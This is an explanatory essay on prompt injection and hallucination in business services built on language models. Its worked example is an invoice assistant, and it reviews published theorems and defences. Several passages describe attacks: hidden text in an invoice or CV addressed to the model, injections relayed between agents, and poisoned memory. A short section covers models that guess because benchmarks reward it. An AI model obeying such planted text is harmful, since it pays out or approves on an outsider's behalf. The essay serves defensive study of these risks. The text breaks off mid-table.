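# Prompt injection and hallucination in business services built on language models, and why ordinary quality assurance cannot prove such services safe

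## Language models in business services and the usual ways of checking software

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over possible continuations. Companies now build these models into services that answer customers, summarise email, write code and prepare payments. The services inherit two faults from the model. Text from outsiders can redirect it (prompt injection), and it can produce fluent falsehoods with no outsider involved (hallucination). Companies have decades of practice in checking software before they rely on it, but how well that practice works for these services depends on what the services consist of.

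### An invoice assistant

A furniture maker buys packing crates under a long-term contract. The price is €12 a crate for orders of 100 or more and €21 for smaller orders, and one clause lets the supplier pass on any rise in packaging tax. An invoice for 400 crates at €21 each, €8,400 in all, arrives by email, but the company owes €4,800. A careful clerk would hold the invoice and write to the supplier.

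The company uses an assistant for this work, and most of the assistant is ordinary code. One program picks the invoice out of the inbox and extracts its text. Another searches the company's files for the matching contract. Engineers use the term "retrieval" for looking up documents and adding them to the prompt so that the model can answer from them. The prompt is all the text the model receives for one answer. In this case it contains the developer's instructions (compare the invoice with the contract, report any difference, fill in the payment form), the clerk's request to process the day's invoices, the email, the invoice and the contract. The model's output is also text: a short note for the clerk, and a few fields with the supplier's name, the account, the amount and a verdict, either "matches contract" or "hold".

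In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) showed how developers were building services on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. A translation service simply joined a fixed instruction to whatever text the customer had typed. Current services label the parts of the prompt, but the model receives the labels in the same stream of text as everything else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that developers mistakenly treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated their instructions from the untrusted content.

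Depending on the service, a person may read the output, or a program may extract the fields. The output may also be a tool call, which another program carries out, for instance by sending an email, querying a database or preparing a payment. A language model that works through a task by making a series of tool calls is an agent. The definition in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that humans check an agent much less often than it acts.

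### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that makes the model act against the developer's or user's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the service. Suppose the developer's instructions send every invoice above €5,000 to a manager, and a clerk words a request so that the model ignores that rule. The clerk has a valid login and is allowed to submit requests, so the violation lies in what this request says.

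An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without a login by placing text in material that the service will read, such as an email or a web page. In the furniture maker's case, a dishonest bookkeeper at the supplier adds a passage to the invoice that no human reader would notice. The passage is addressed to the model and makes the verdict field read "matches contract". The payment form is then filled in for €8,400. The clerk has done nothing wrong, and the invoice looks normal when the clerk opens it.

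Attackers can also deliver instructions by routes other than email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, sorted the delivery routes by who has to do what. An attacker can leave text on a public page and rely on a search to fetch it, send it to an assistant that processes mail, or trick users into pasting it. Text on a web page could steer the chat assistant in Microsoft's browser even when visitors could not see it. David C gives an office example similar to the invoice, in which a recruiter's system scores CVs and a candidate hides a line in one telling the model to approve it.

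Jailbreaking is getting a model to break its maker's rules, typically to obtain content that the maker prohibits for everyone. People often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, and official documents have also confused the two. The taxonomy of attacks that the US standards agency NIST published in January 2024 put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes them by the adversary's goal, which is to obtain prohibited content in a jailbreak and to replace the instructions that the service was supposed to follow in an injection. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a request for something that is not permitted in any context, such as instructions for weaponizing a pathogen, and a direct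 injection as a request that conflicts with limits set by the particular developer.

A model's maker can train it to refuse the pathogen request wherever it appears. No maker can do the same for "approve this invoice", because those words are a normal instruction from the finance manager and an attack when they appear inside the invoice, and only their origin distinguishes the two. A model that is very hard to jailbreak may therefore still be easy to inject, so a vendor's jailbreaking figures give a buyer poor evidence of how well the model resists injection.

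In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection", and a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" the same month. Willison independently proposed the term "prompt injection" that September, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples that worked on GPT-3, and it spread from there. Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in February 2023 and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, among other systems. Later that year the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose lists of common flaws many developers work from, ranked prompt injection, in both forms, first among the ten main risks for applications built on language models (OWASP, 2023). It kept first place in the August 2026 edition, for which OWASP (2026) tested the experts' ranking against thousands of recorded incidents.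 Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that a ranking by raw incident counts would have left prompt injection out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the record would look the same if there were simply few successful attackers, so first place is best read as the judgement of practitioners.

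### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model produces with no attacker involved. The closest entry on the OWASP list is "misinformation", which Infosecurity Magazine describes as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that appears credible enough to influence a person's decision or an automated step. Its causes include hallucination, ambiguous prompts and biased data. Misinformation is seventh on the 2026 list, up from ninth, although it is among the leading risks by recorded incidents. The experts thus rank misinformation lower than the incident record would, and prompt injection higher.

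Some hallucinations contradict the documents supplied in the prompt. For example, suppose the same invoice has no hidden passage, and the supplier's bookkeeper has picked the small-order price by mistake. The model's note gives €21 as the contract price for 400 crates and the verdict "matches contract", but the contract in the prompt gives €12 for that quantity.

Other hallucinations contradict facts about the world. Suppose the note instead attributes the higher price to a packaging tax rise of €9 a crate in January, which never happened, and says that the contract lets the supplier pass the rise on. The contract does contain that clause, and the arithmetic is correct (12 + 9 = 21). A reviewer who compares the note with the contract will find nothing wrong, because no document in the prompt gives the tax rate. The reviewer would need an outside source to catch the error.

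Retrieval helps with some of these problems more than others. With the contract in the prompt, the model can base its answer on the text, and a reviewer can check the answer against it. But if the search returns last year's contract, the model can report its terms accurately and still be wrong about what the company owes. Checking an answer for contradictions with the retrieved documents is therefore not enough to show that it is true.

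In the dishonest bookkeeper's case and in both of the honest one's, the furniture maker pays the same supplier €8,400, which is €3,600 too much, on the basis of the same verdict, so the bank statement looks the same in all three. Finding out whether the overpayment was fraud or a mistake requires the original invoice file and a record of the model's input and output, which is one reason to keep the full logs that David C recommends considering. The cause also affects what to expect next month. Accidental errors occur on whichever invoices happen to trigger them, for large and small amounts, and sometimes in the company's favour. A bookkeeper who has found text that produces the desired verdict can put it on every invoice and choose the price.

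### Five routes from a wrong output to harm

A false verdict harms nobody while it sits in a log. Something has to pick it up.

A customer, or anyone else outside the company who deals with it, can rely on a wrong answer from the assistant. Suppose a supplier writes to ask whether €21 is now the agreed price, and the assistant wrongly confirms it. The supplier schedules the next delivery at that price, and the company is in a dispute before any money has moved. People have much less practice in distrusting an assistant on a company's own website than in distrusting a suspicious email, and Greshake and colleagues pointed out early that models state wrong things as confidently as right ones.

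An employee can rely on the model's output. A clerk, for example, sees a two-line note, the words "matches contract" and a button that releases the payment. This is nominally human review. Syed and colleagues identify approval fatigue and automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine proposes, as the usual problems with such designs. After several hundred correct verdicts, very few people will open the contract to check the next one. Greshake and colleagues expected people to be misled more easily when information is hard to verify, for instance when it comes from a large document, and a supply contract with three annexes is such a document.

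The payment system reads the amount and the verdict from fields in the model's output, and a false "matches contract" has the same format as a true one. OWASP's 2023 list uses the term insecure output handling for cases where a system accepts a model's output without scrutiny and so exposes the systems behind it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list has a similar entry, improper output handling, in tenth place. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes how such an error can spread through a chain of agents. An agent that checks compliance receives a doctored response from a tool and issues an approval, which the coordinating agent forwards without checking it again. When Paul and Nandy attacked a six-agent system they had built to analyse financial documents, injected text that travelled in messages between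 agents succeeded in 31% of attempts. This is good evidence that such attacks can work, but weak evidence of how often they would succeed today, because the models dated from 2024 and the figure takes the worst result of three models for each attack.

If an assistant can release payments through a tool call, nobody has a chance to object before the payment is made. OWASP calls the underlying weakness excessive agency, and its 2026 list moved it from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine lists the causes as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. To estimate the possible damage, David C suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and asking what the worst case would be. By that measure, a tool that can only pay accounts already on file is a modest danger, and one that can also register a new account is a serious one. Harm can also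 occur without an attacker, because a hallucination can become an incorrect tool call and then influence the steps after it, as Syed and colleagues note.

Finally, the service can store the output and read it again later. Suppose the assistant saves a line in the supplier's file giving the hallucinated €21 as the agreed price. Next month, retrieval finds that line and adds it to the prompt, where it looks like any other company record. The model answers accurately from it, and the company overpays again. Greshake and colleagues described the hostile version, in which an injection copied into a model's memory persists between sessions or reaches other applications that share the memory. In both cases, deleting the original email would leave the stored copy in place.

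### Ordinary quality assurance

Suppose the furniture maker had commissioned payment software with no language model in it. Checking it would begin with a requirement, a statement of what the software must do that is precise enough for someone to tell whether it does. One requirement might be that the system holds any invoice whose unit price is above the contract price. A test case applies the requirement to a specific situation, such as 400 crates invoiced at €21 under the contract described above. The tester writes down the expected result, "hold", before running the test. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. Here it compares the output with the single word "hold", an expected value, but an oracle can also be a rule, a person or, in newer practice, another model.

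Testers check only some of the possible invoices, chosen where programmers tend to make mistakes. Those mistakes are mostly at boundaries, such as between an order of 99 crates and one of 100, or between a price of €12.00 and one of €12.01. Testers skip orders of 101, 102 and 103 crates because the same code that handles 100 handles them too, and if it is right for one, it is right for the rest. This inference is a large part of why software can be checked with relatively few tests.

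Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run, usually as a share of its lines or branches. The price rule depends on two yes-or-no questions (is the order 100 or more, and is the price too high?), so four test cases can run every combination. Coverage shows which parts of the program the tests have missed, but even full coverage does not prove the program correct, because a requirement may be wrong or missing.

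Changing one part of a program can break another. After each change, developers therefore rerun regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. Large companies keep thousands of these tests and run them automatically. If a test passed yesterday and fails today, developers look for what changed in between. This search makes sense only because the program gives the same result for the same input.

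Ordinary tests check whether software works for people who use it normally. A penetration test checks whether an attacker could break in. The company pays specialists to try, agrees with them which systems they may attack and for how long, and receives a list of the weaknesses they found. An empty list means only that this team found none within those limits. For services built on language models, researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal. This rate depends on who attacks, how often they try and what counts as success. It can be very different under an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or adjusts using knowledge of the defence.

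When a test or an attacker reveals a flaw, the developers change the code to remove it and send this patch to everyone who runs the software. The best patches prevent a whole class of flaws, as developers did with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The team then adds the attack to its regression tests and moves on to other work.

All of this still applies to the mail program, the contract search and the payment form, which make up most of the invoice assistant. The company can also move work from the model to ordinary code. A few lines could compare the invoiced price with the contract price and block the payment if the invoiced price is too high. This is a deterministic safeguard, a check or limit outside the model that gives the same result for the same input. It would stop the €8,400 in the injected case and in both hallucinated ones, without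 anyone having to know which had occurred, provided the code takes neither price from the model's output.

This vocabulary fits the model itself less well. The verdict field can have an expected result, but the note has no single correct wording that a tester could write down in advance. No line of code contains the misreading of the price clause, so there is no line to patch. It is also much less clear what a pass on 400 crates implies about the 401st. In security, residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place and that someone must accept. David C tells the owners of these systems to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, and adds that if a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

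## Theory: why instructions and data cannot be kept apart

### The comparison with SQL injection

Suppose the furniture maker's website has a search box for product names. Older web programs pasted a visitor's text into the middle of a database command. With the right punctuation, a visitor could end the product name early, and the database would run the rest of the text as a command. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot for the product name and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for that slot. The text cannot change what the command does, so if a visitor types database commands, the database just looks for a product with that name.

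David C argues that prompt injection has no such fix. Parameterised queries work because a database executes commands but only stores or compares data. A language model processes its whole prompt in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), so no part of the prompt can be restricted to data such as the text of an invoice. Developers can try to detect injected text, mark the data sections, or train the model to give instructions priority. In David C's view, all of these impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks, so prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely did. Even with a fix available, SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s, did not peak until around 2010, when many websites already depended on unprotected databases.

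The "next token" argument is a little too quick, because a program that only predicts tokens can still learn that text labelled as a document should rarely change the task. Current models have learned this to some degree, but they do not enforce it as a database does, with code that applies to every input and that a programmer can read. They have only a tendency learned from examples, and its strength varies with the text. According to a passage that Willison (2025) posted that October, models have no mechanism for marking the privileges of a token.

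### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. The supplier's bookkeeper cannot open the furniture maker's payment form, but the assistant can, so the bookkeeper only has to influence the assistant.

In ordinary software, the deputy can prevent this by recording who made each request and checking that person's rights before acting. A printing service asked to overwrite the payroll file checks whether the requester may write to that file, and refuses if not. This check depends on knowing which request came from whom. In the invoice assistant, the developer's rules, the clerk's request and the supplier's invoice all feed into one output, and nothing in the words "matches contract" shows which of them was responsible. This is why David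 C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises limiting what the deputy can do.

A company can look for SQL injection by searching its code for commands that include text typed by users, and it can replace each one it finds. A similar search of the invoice assistant would find the line that adds the invoice to the prompt, but the assistant cannot work without that line.

### The inseparability theorem

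*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) tries to turn this kind of argument into a proof. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A standard model uses one table of embeddings for the whole prompt, so "pay" becomes the same numbers whether the developer or the supplier wrote it. The theorem covers models that meet three conditions. They process trusted and untrusted text together in this way, they have no built-in barrier between the two that outsiders cannot tamper with, and they use the same computation to make control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool.

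"Semantic-faithful control" is the property that outside text can influence a control decision only through its meaning, not its wording or encoding. Translating an invoice from German into English, or adding a row of meaningless characters at the bottom, should not change the verdict. Formally, if two outside texts mean the same, the model must give each control decision exactly the same probability for both, whatever trusted instructions come before them.

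The proof starts from the fact that instructions and data use many of the same words. Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts with ordinary user messages and found that, depending on the model, 62% to 82% of the tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages. The embedding of a word like "pay" is therefore not enough to tell whether the word came from an instruction or from data.

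A standard result in statistics then limits how accurately any detector can recover the origin of a text from its representation. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance. TV is 0 when the two kinds of text have identical representations and 1 when their representations never overlap, so the error can reach zero only if there is no overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time.

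Outside text must also be able to influence the decision. Through attention, a model builds each new representation as a weighted mix of earlier ones. Giving the invoice's tokens zero weight everywhere would stop them from influencing the decision, but it would also stop the assistant from reading the invoice.

Finally, the same invoice can be written in a practically endless number of ways, and training can include only some of them. Unless the design forces the model to treat them all alike, correct behaviour on the versions in the training set does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

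The argument holds up to this point, given its assumptions, but the last lines of the proof go from "cannot guarantee" to "fails", which does not follow. A model without a guarantee may still never fail. The evidence that real models do fail comes from experiments. Pant and colleagues cite strings of meaningless text, published in 2023, that made several models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. In their own trial, two small models refused the harmful request under all five kinds of injection, although the length and phrasing of the refusals changed.

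Semantic-faithful control also differs from what the furniture maker needs. A model would have this property in full if it obeyed every command in every invoice, however the supplier worded it, but would violate it if a stray comma raised its chance of approving an invoice from one in a million to two in a million. The argument still supports the weaker conclusion that no finite set of examples can show that a model resists every wording of every injection. This conclusion does not depend on shared embeddings, and it applies equally to a spam filter or anything else that learns from examples.

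The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that the representations of instructions and data still overlap where the model makes its decision. After the first layer of processing, the representation of "pay" also reflects its position and the words around it, so the developer's "pay" and the supplier's begin to differ. To support the assumption, Pant and colleagues measured the distance between system prompts and user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The distance rose from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at the last layer, which they interpret as incomplete separation. However, their measure can stay below its maximum even for groups that never overlap, and their two groups of text differed in subject matter as well as origin.

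*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides better support with its finding that models identify the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label. Attackers choose how their text sounds, so overlap is likely in an attack.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem allows for a model that fails on one wording in a trillion. That failure rate would be excellent if suppliers picked their wordings at random, but an attacker searches for a wording that fails. The risk therefore depends on how long the search takes, which the theorem does not establish. Pant and colleagues derive a bound on detection error that includes the attacker's computing budget, but they state that they expect the bound to grow with the budget and have not proved it. Neither result is enough to work out whether a working attack on a particular assistant would take an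 afternoon or ten years.

### The defense trilemma

Companies that cannot change the model often put a filter in front of it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They gave every prompt a score for how unsafe the model's response to it would be, and counted scores below a chosen threshold as safe. They then proved that no filter can have all three of the following properties:

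- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. If two invoices differ by a comma, the filter cannot leave one alone and delete half of the other.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged, so an honest invoice reaches the model word for word.
- It is complete, meaning that every prompt is safe after filtering, whatever it was before.

To see why, suppose all prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, with each prompt's position equal to its score, and the threshold is 0.5. The filter leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged because it is safe, including those at 0.49 and 0.4999. Because the filter is continuous and leaves prompts arbitrarily close to 0.5 unchanged, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged. That prompt's score is still 0.5 after filtering, which is not below the threshold, so the filter is not complete.

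The general proof works the same way whenever the prompts form a connected space, as the points on a line do. Bhatt and colleagues checked it by computer using the proof language Lean. The logic is therefore sound, but this check cannot establish that real prompts are connected in this way.

Any two of the properties can hold together. A filter that leaves everything below 0.5 alone and sends everything else to 0 is complete and spares safe prompts, but it is not continuous, because it jumps at 0.5. Replacing every prompt with the same harmless sentence is continuous and complete, but it makes the assistant useless. Doing nothing is continuous and changes no safe prompt, but it is not complete.

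The basic theorem guarantees only that some prompt gets through with a score exactly at the threshold, which Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge is harmless if responses at that level are harmless. A stronger version shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if the score rises beyond the threshold faster than the filter can bring it down. The condition is G > ℓ(K + 1), where G is how steeply the score rises beyond the threshold, K is the largest factor by which the filter stretches the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the most the score changes per unit of distance that the filter moves a prompt.

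Bhatt and colleagues tested this theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They used requests for prohibited content, so the test was more about jailbreaking than injection. They sorted the requests into 82 cells of a grid, by how indirectly each one asked and how much it invoked authority. The formula correctly predicted three cells that would stay unsafe under one continuous filter, but that filter would be useless in practice. It moved requests almost at right angles to the direction in which danger fell, and it left 68 cells unsafe, compared with 66 without a filter. Among the discontinuous filters, those that could move requests farthest left no cells unsafe.

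Continuity is the condition that real filters are most likely to break. A filter that either blocks a prompt or lets it through is discontinuous by design, and Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem does not cover blocklists or yes-or-no classifiers. They also exclude output checks, human review and changes to the model itself. Real prompts are also strings of tokens, with no prompt halfway between "€12" and "€21". Bhatt and colleagues answer that one can draw a continuous surface through any finite set of observed scores. That is true, but the point on the surface that gets past the filter may then correspond to no text anyone could type.

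The theorem also has a version for finite sets of prompts, which does not assume continuity. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe one safe, it must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. For example, when it cleans up a doctored invoice, the result may be identical to an honest invoice. That would suit the furniture maker. The main drawback is that any log or alarm has to capture the invoice before it is filtered, because the filter removes the evidence. The theorem therefore does not rule out a complete filter for actual text. Such a filter would be hard to build, however, because it would have to recognise every doctored invoice, and if it relies on a learned model to do so, the problem of endless wordings returns.

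### Models that mark instructions and data separately

The program that assembles the prompt knows which text came from the invoice. Some researchers have built this information into the model instead of adding it to the text as labels. The inseparability theorem may not cover their designs.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, did this by rotating the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. The model takes the numbers in an embedding two at a time and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). "Pay" in the invoice therefore starts out with different numbers from "pay" in the instructions. Nothing the supplier writes can undo this, because the rotation depends on where the text came from. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary examples of instructions and data, without any attacks.

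In the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly from the start, while in the standard version this took several layers of processing. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem calls for. Injected instructions still sometimes worked. Averaged over six models, ASIDE cut the attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests, but only from 45% to 36% on another. When the researchers gave the injected text the embeddings of instructions, the model carried it out almost twice as often, so the marking does have an effect. But the marking only provides information, and the model still has to learn from examples what to do with it.

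ASIDE therefore removes the shared embeddings that the theorem depends on, but two other parts of the argument remain. Text from the invoice still reaches the decision, and training still covers only some wordings.

Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges, without tool calls. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and the model lost the ability to make usable tool calls. Their own method adjusts the model's attention heads, the units that determine how much weight to give to each part of the prompt. Each head gets a trained multiplier that scales the weight of untrusted text. If a head would have split its attention equally between the clerk's request and the invoice, a multiplier of 0.1 on the invoice reduces its share from 50% to about 9%. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the method adds only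 46,080 numbers.

Against attackers trained to adapt, the design cut the highest success rate on GPT-OSS-20B from 97% to 10%. Attackers with full access to the model's internals still succeeded in half of the test cases, but they needed about three times as much computation. One would expect the protection to be partial, because a multiplier can come close to zero but never reach it, and training raised the relative weight of untrusted text in a minority of heads. Shilov and colleagues write that no finite evaluation can establish security against attackers who adapt. *Heads of Security* is evidence that design can make attacks harder, which is consistent with the theorems.

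*Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes another method in development, which uses annotations outside the token sequence. These leave the model's weights unchanged and can be switched on or off for each request. The paper's comparison of published methods shows that better separation of instructions and data tends to come with some loss of usefulness.

Pant and colleagues name three stricter designs to which the theorem would not apply: separate processing for trusted and untrusted text with a narrow interface between them, a hard block on attention from control decisions to untrusted text, and a program outside the model that makes the control decisions. For the invoice assistant, the first two conflict with the purpose of the service, since the verdict has to depend on what the invoice contains. The third amounts to the price check in ordinary code, and it works for decisions that somebody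 can write down as a rule.

### True and false claims that look the same

Even perfect separation of instructions and data would leave one kind of attack possible. Suppose the supplier's email falsely states that the purchasing manager agreed on Tuesday to €21 a crate for this order. That statement is data, not an instruction, and it is directly relevant to whether to pay.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves a result that holds for any architecture. Suppose a bookkeeper tells an assistant that the manager agreed to a payment, and the assistant has exactly the same evidence whether the claim is true or invented. It must then pay with the same probability, p, in both cases. The chance of paying the dishonest bookkeeper is p and the chance of refusing the honest one is 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An assistant that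 pays in only 10% of such frauds therefore refuses 90% of the equivalent honest requests.

The proof assumes that the two situations look identical, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that not every service need face such a pair. Better evidence can distinguish the two, and here a phone call to the manager would be enough. A human clerk with no phone would have the same problem as the assistant, so it is hardly peculiar to language models. But it does mean that a product that scans for hidden instructions is checking for the wrong thing. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's injection detectors on 8,400 business emails, half of which contained a claim that the assistant was already authorised to act. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two halves apart.

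The furniture maker could accept only the prices in its own contract file, whatever an email claims. The bookkeeper's story would then have no effect, but the assistant would also hold up an honest invoice whenever the manager had agreed to a new price and forgotten to file it.

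## Theory: why language models state falsehoods

A language model can also state falsehoods when nothing in its prompt is deceptive. The most developed theory of why is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this leads to falsehoods even if the text contains no errors. In post-training, developers turn the resulting base model into an assistant, largely by rewarding good responses. They argue that this fails to remove the falsehoods because the usual tests reward guessing.

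### Generating a statement and judging it

The first half of the theory rests on a comparison between writing true statements and recognising them. A base model gives every possible text a probability, so anyone can turn it into a classifier with a simple rule: label a text "valid" if its probability is above some cut-off, and "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues consider how this classifier would do on a test in which half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. They prove that a model whose classifier does badly must also generate many errors:

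err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model's output is an error.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the classifier labels wrongly.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses among all plausible ones. The classifier's cut-off is 1/|E|.
- δ measures calibration, the match between the model's probabilities and real frequencies. Take all the texts that the model rates above the cut-off. δ is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the source of the training data.

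Suppose someone asks a base model for the birthday of the supplier's bookkeeper, which the training data never mention. Leaving out leap years, 364 dates are wrong, and two responses are valid: the right date and "I don't know". Suppose also that people answer this question with a date in the kind of text the model imitates. Nothing in the training data favours one date, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No response is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

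A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors here. Its classifier still rejects the true date, so err_iiv is still 0.5. But the model puts all its probability on a response that never appears as an answer to this question in the source text, so δ is 1. The bound then falls below zero and no longer rules out any error rate. A model that always names the same wrong date also has a δ of 1, so poor calibration allows a model to avoid errors but does not ensure that it will.

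The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice the chance that the test picks it. The factor of 2 comes from this. For true statements that the classifier rejects, the proof uses calibration. A well-calibrated model puts about as much probability below the cut-off as the source text does. Valid responses below the cut-off have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| valid responses and each of these gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the probability below the cut-off must go to errors.

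Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards the model for giving high probability to the text it sees. If the texts above the cut-off had too much or too little probability in total, scaling all their probabilities by one factor would improve the model's score. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions fit this, since GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after post-training. Companies almost always buy post-trained models, so although the bound explains where the falsehoods start, it cannot supply an error rate for a product.

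### Facts that appear once

To get from a single birthday to an error rate for birthdays in general, Kalai and colleagues use a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much is missing from a sample. Suppose the training data mention birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. The chance that the next mention would be of someone new is then about 20%. The training data contain nothing about these new people's birthdays, but if a base model is calibrated, it gives dates for them anyway, and nearly all are wrong. It should therefore be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. The birthdays mentioned once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may well have memorised those it saw.

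Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that left out prompts and "I don't know". Under the newer theorem, with 99% probability, err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ, where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once and N is the number of examples. If sr is 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate for a calibrated model is 18% with 100 million examples but less than 8% with one million. The "20% for 20%" rule is a good approximation only for very large collections. For those collections, the theorem also has a matching upper limit, so a calibrated model can get close to the estimate.

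Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that choose each word from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the slope of the simple rule, but calibration also got worse, which weakens the bound. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made calibration worse by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut false output by up to 40%. These results support the mechanism well, although a toy model trained on film facts is very different from a commercial assistant.

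*Innovation* (2026) criticizes the 2024 framework for having no notion of truth beyond what the source text can contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, including the correct price in a private contract. The 2025 version avoids most of this problem because whoever applies it decides which statements are errors, and the proof requires only that the source text contain none of those errors.

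Models can also state falsehoods when the relevant facts are common in their training data. Country capitals and the titles of books and articles both appear often. Models rarely get capitals wrong, as one would expect, but they are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models that represent such facts poorly. They give a simpler example of a poor model in which no fact is missing. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Counting letters is awkward for models because they process tokens instead, but DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing, spelled the word out and found one.

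### Why later training leaves the fault in place

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and many techniques do reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination on the way developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points from guessing, and gets 0 for answering "I don't know". Even a random guess at the bookkeeper's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

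Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer with factual errors.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini would have scored higher if even a tenth of a point had been deducted for each wrong answer. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from declining to answer, not from a loss of knowledge. When both models' prompts specified that only right answers counted, it answered nearly everything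 and scored slightly higher than o4-mini.

They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If p is the model's chance of being right, a guess scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average. This is positive exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold.

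| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess when 30% sure | Expected score of a guess when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
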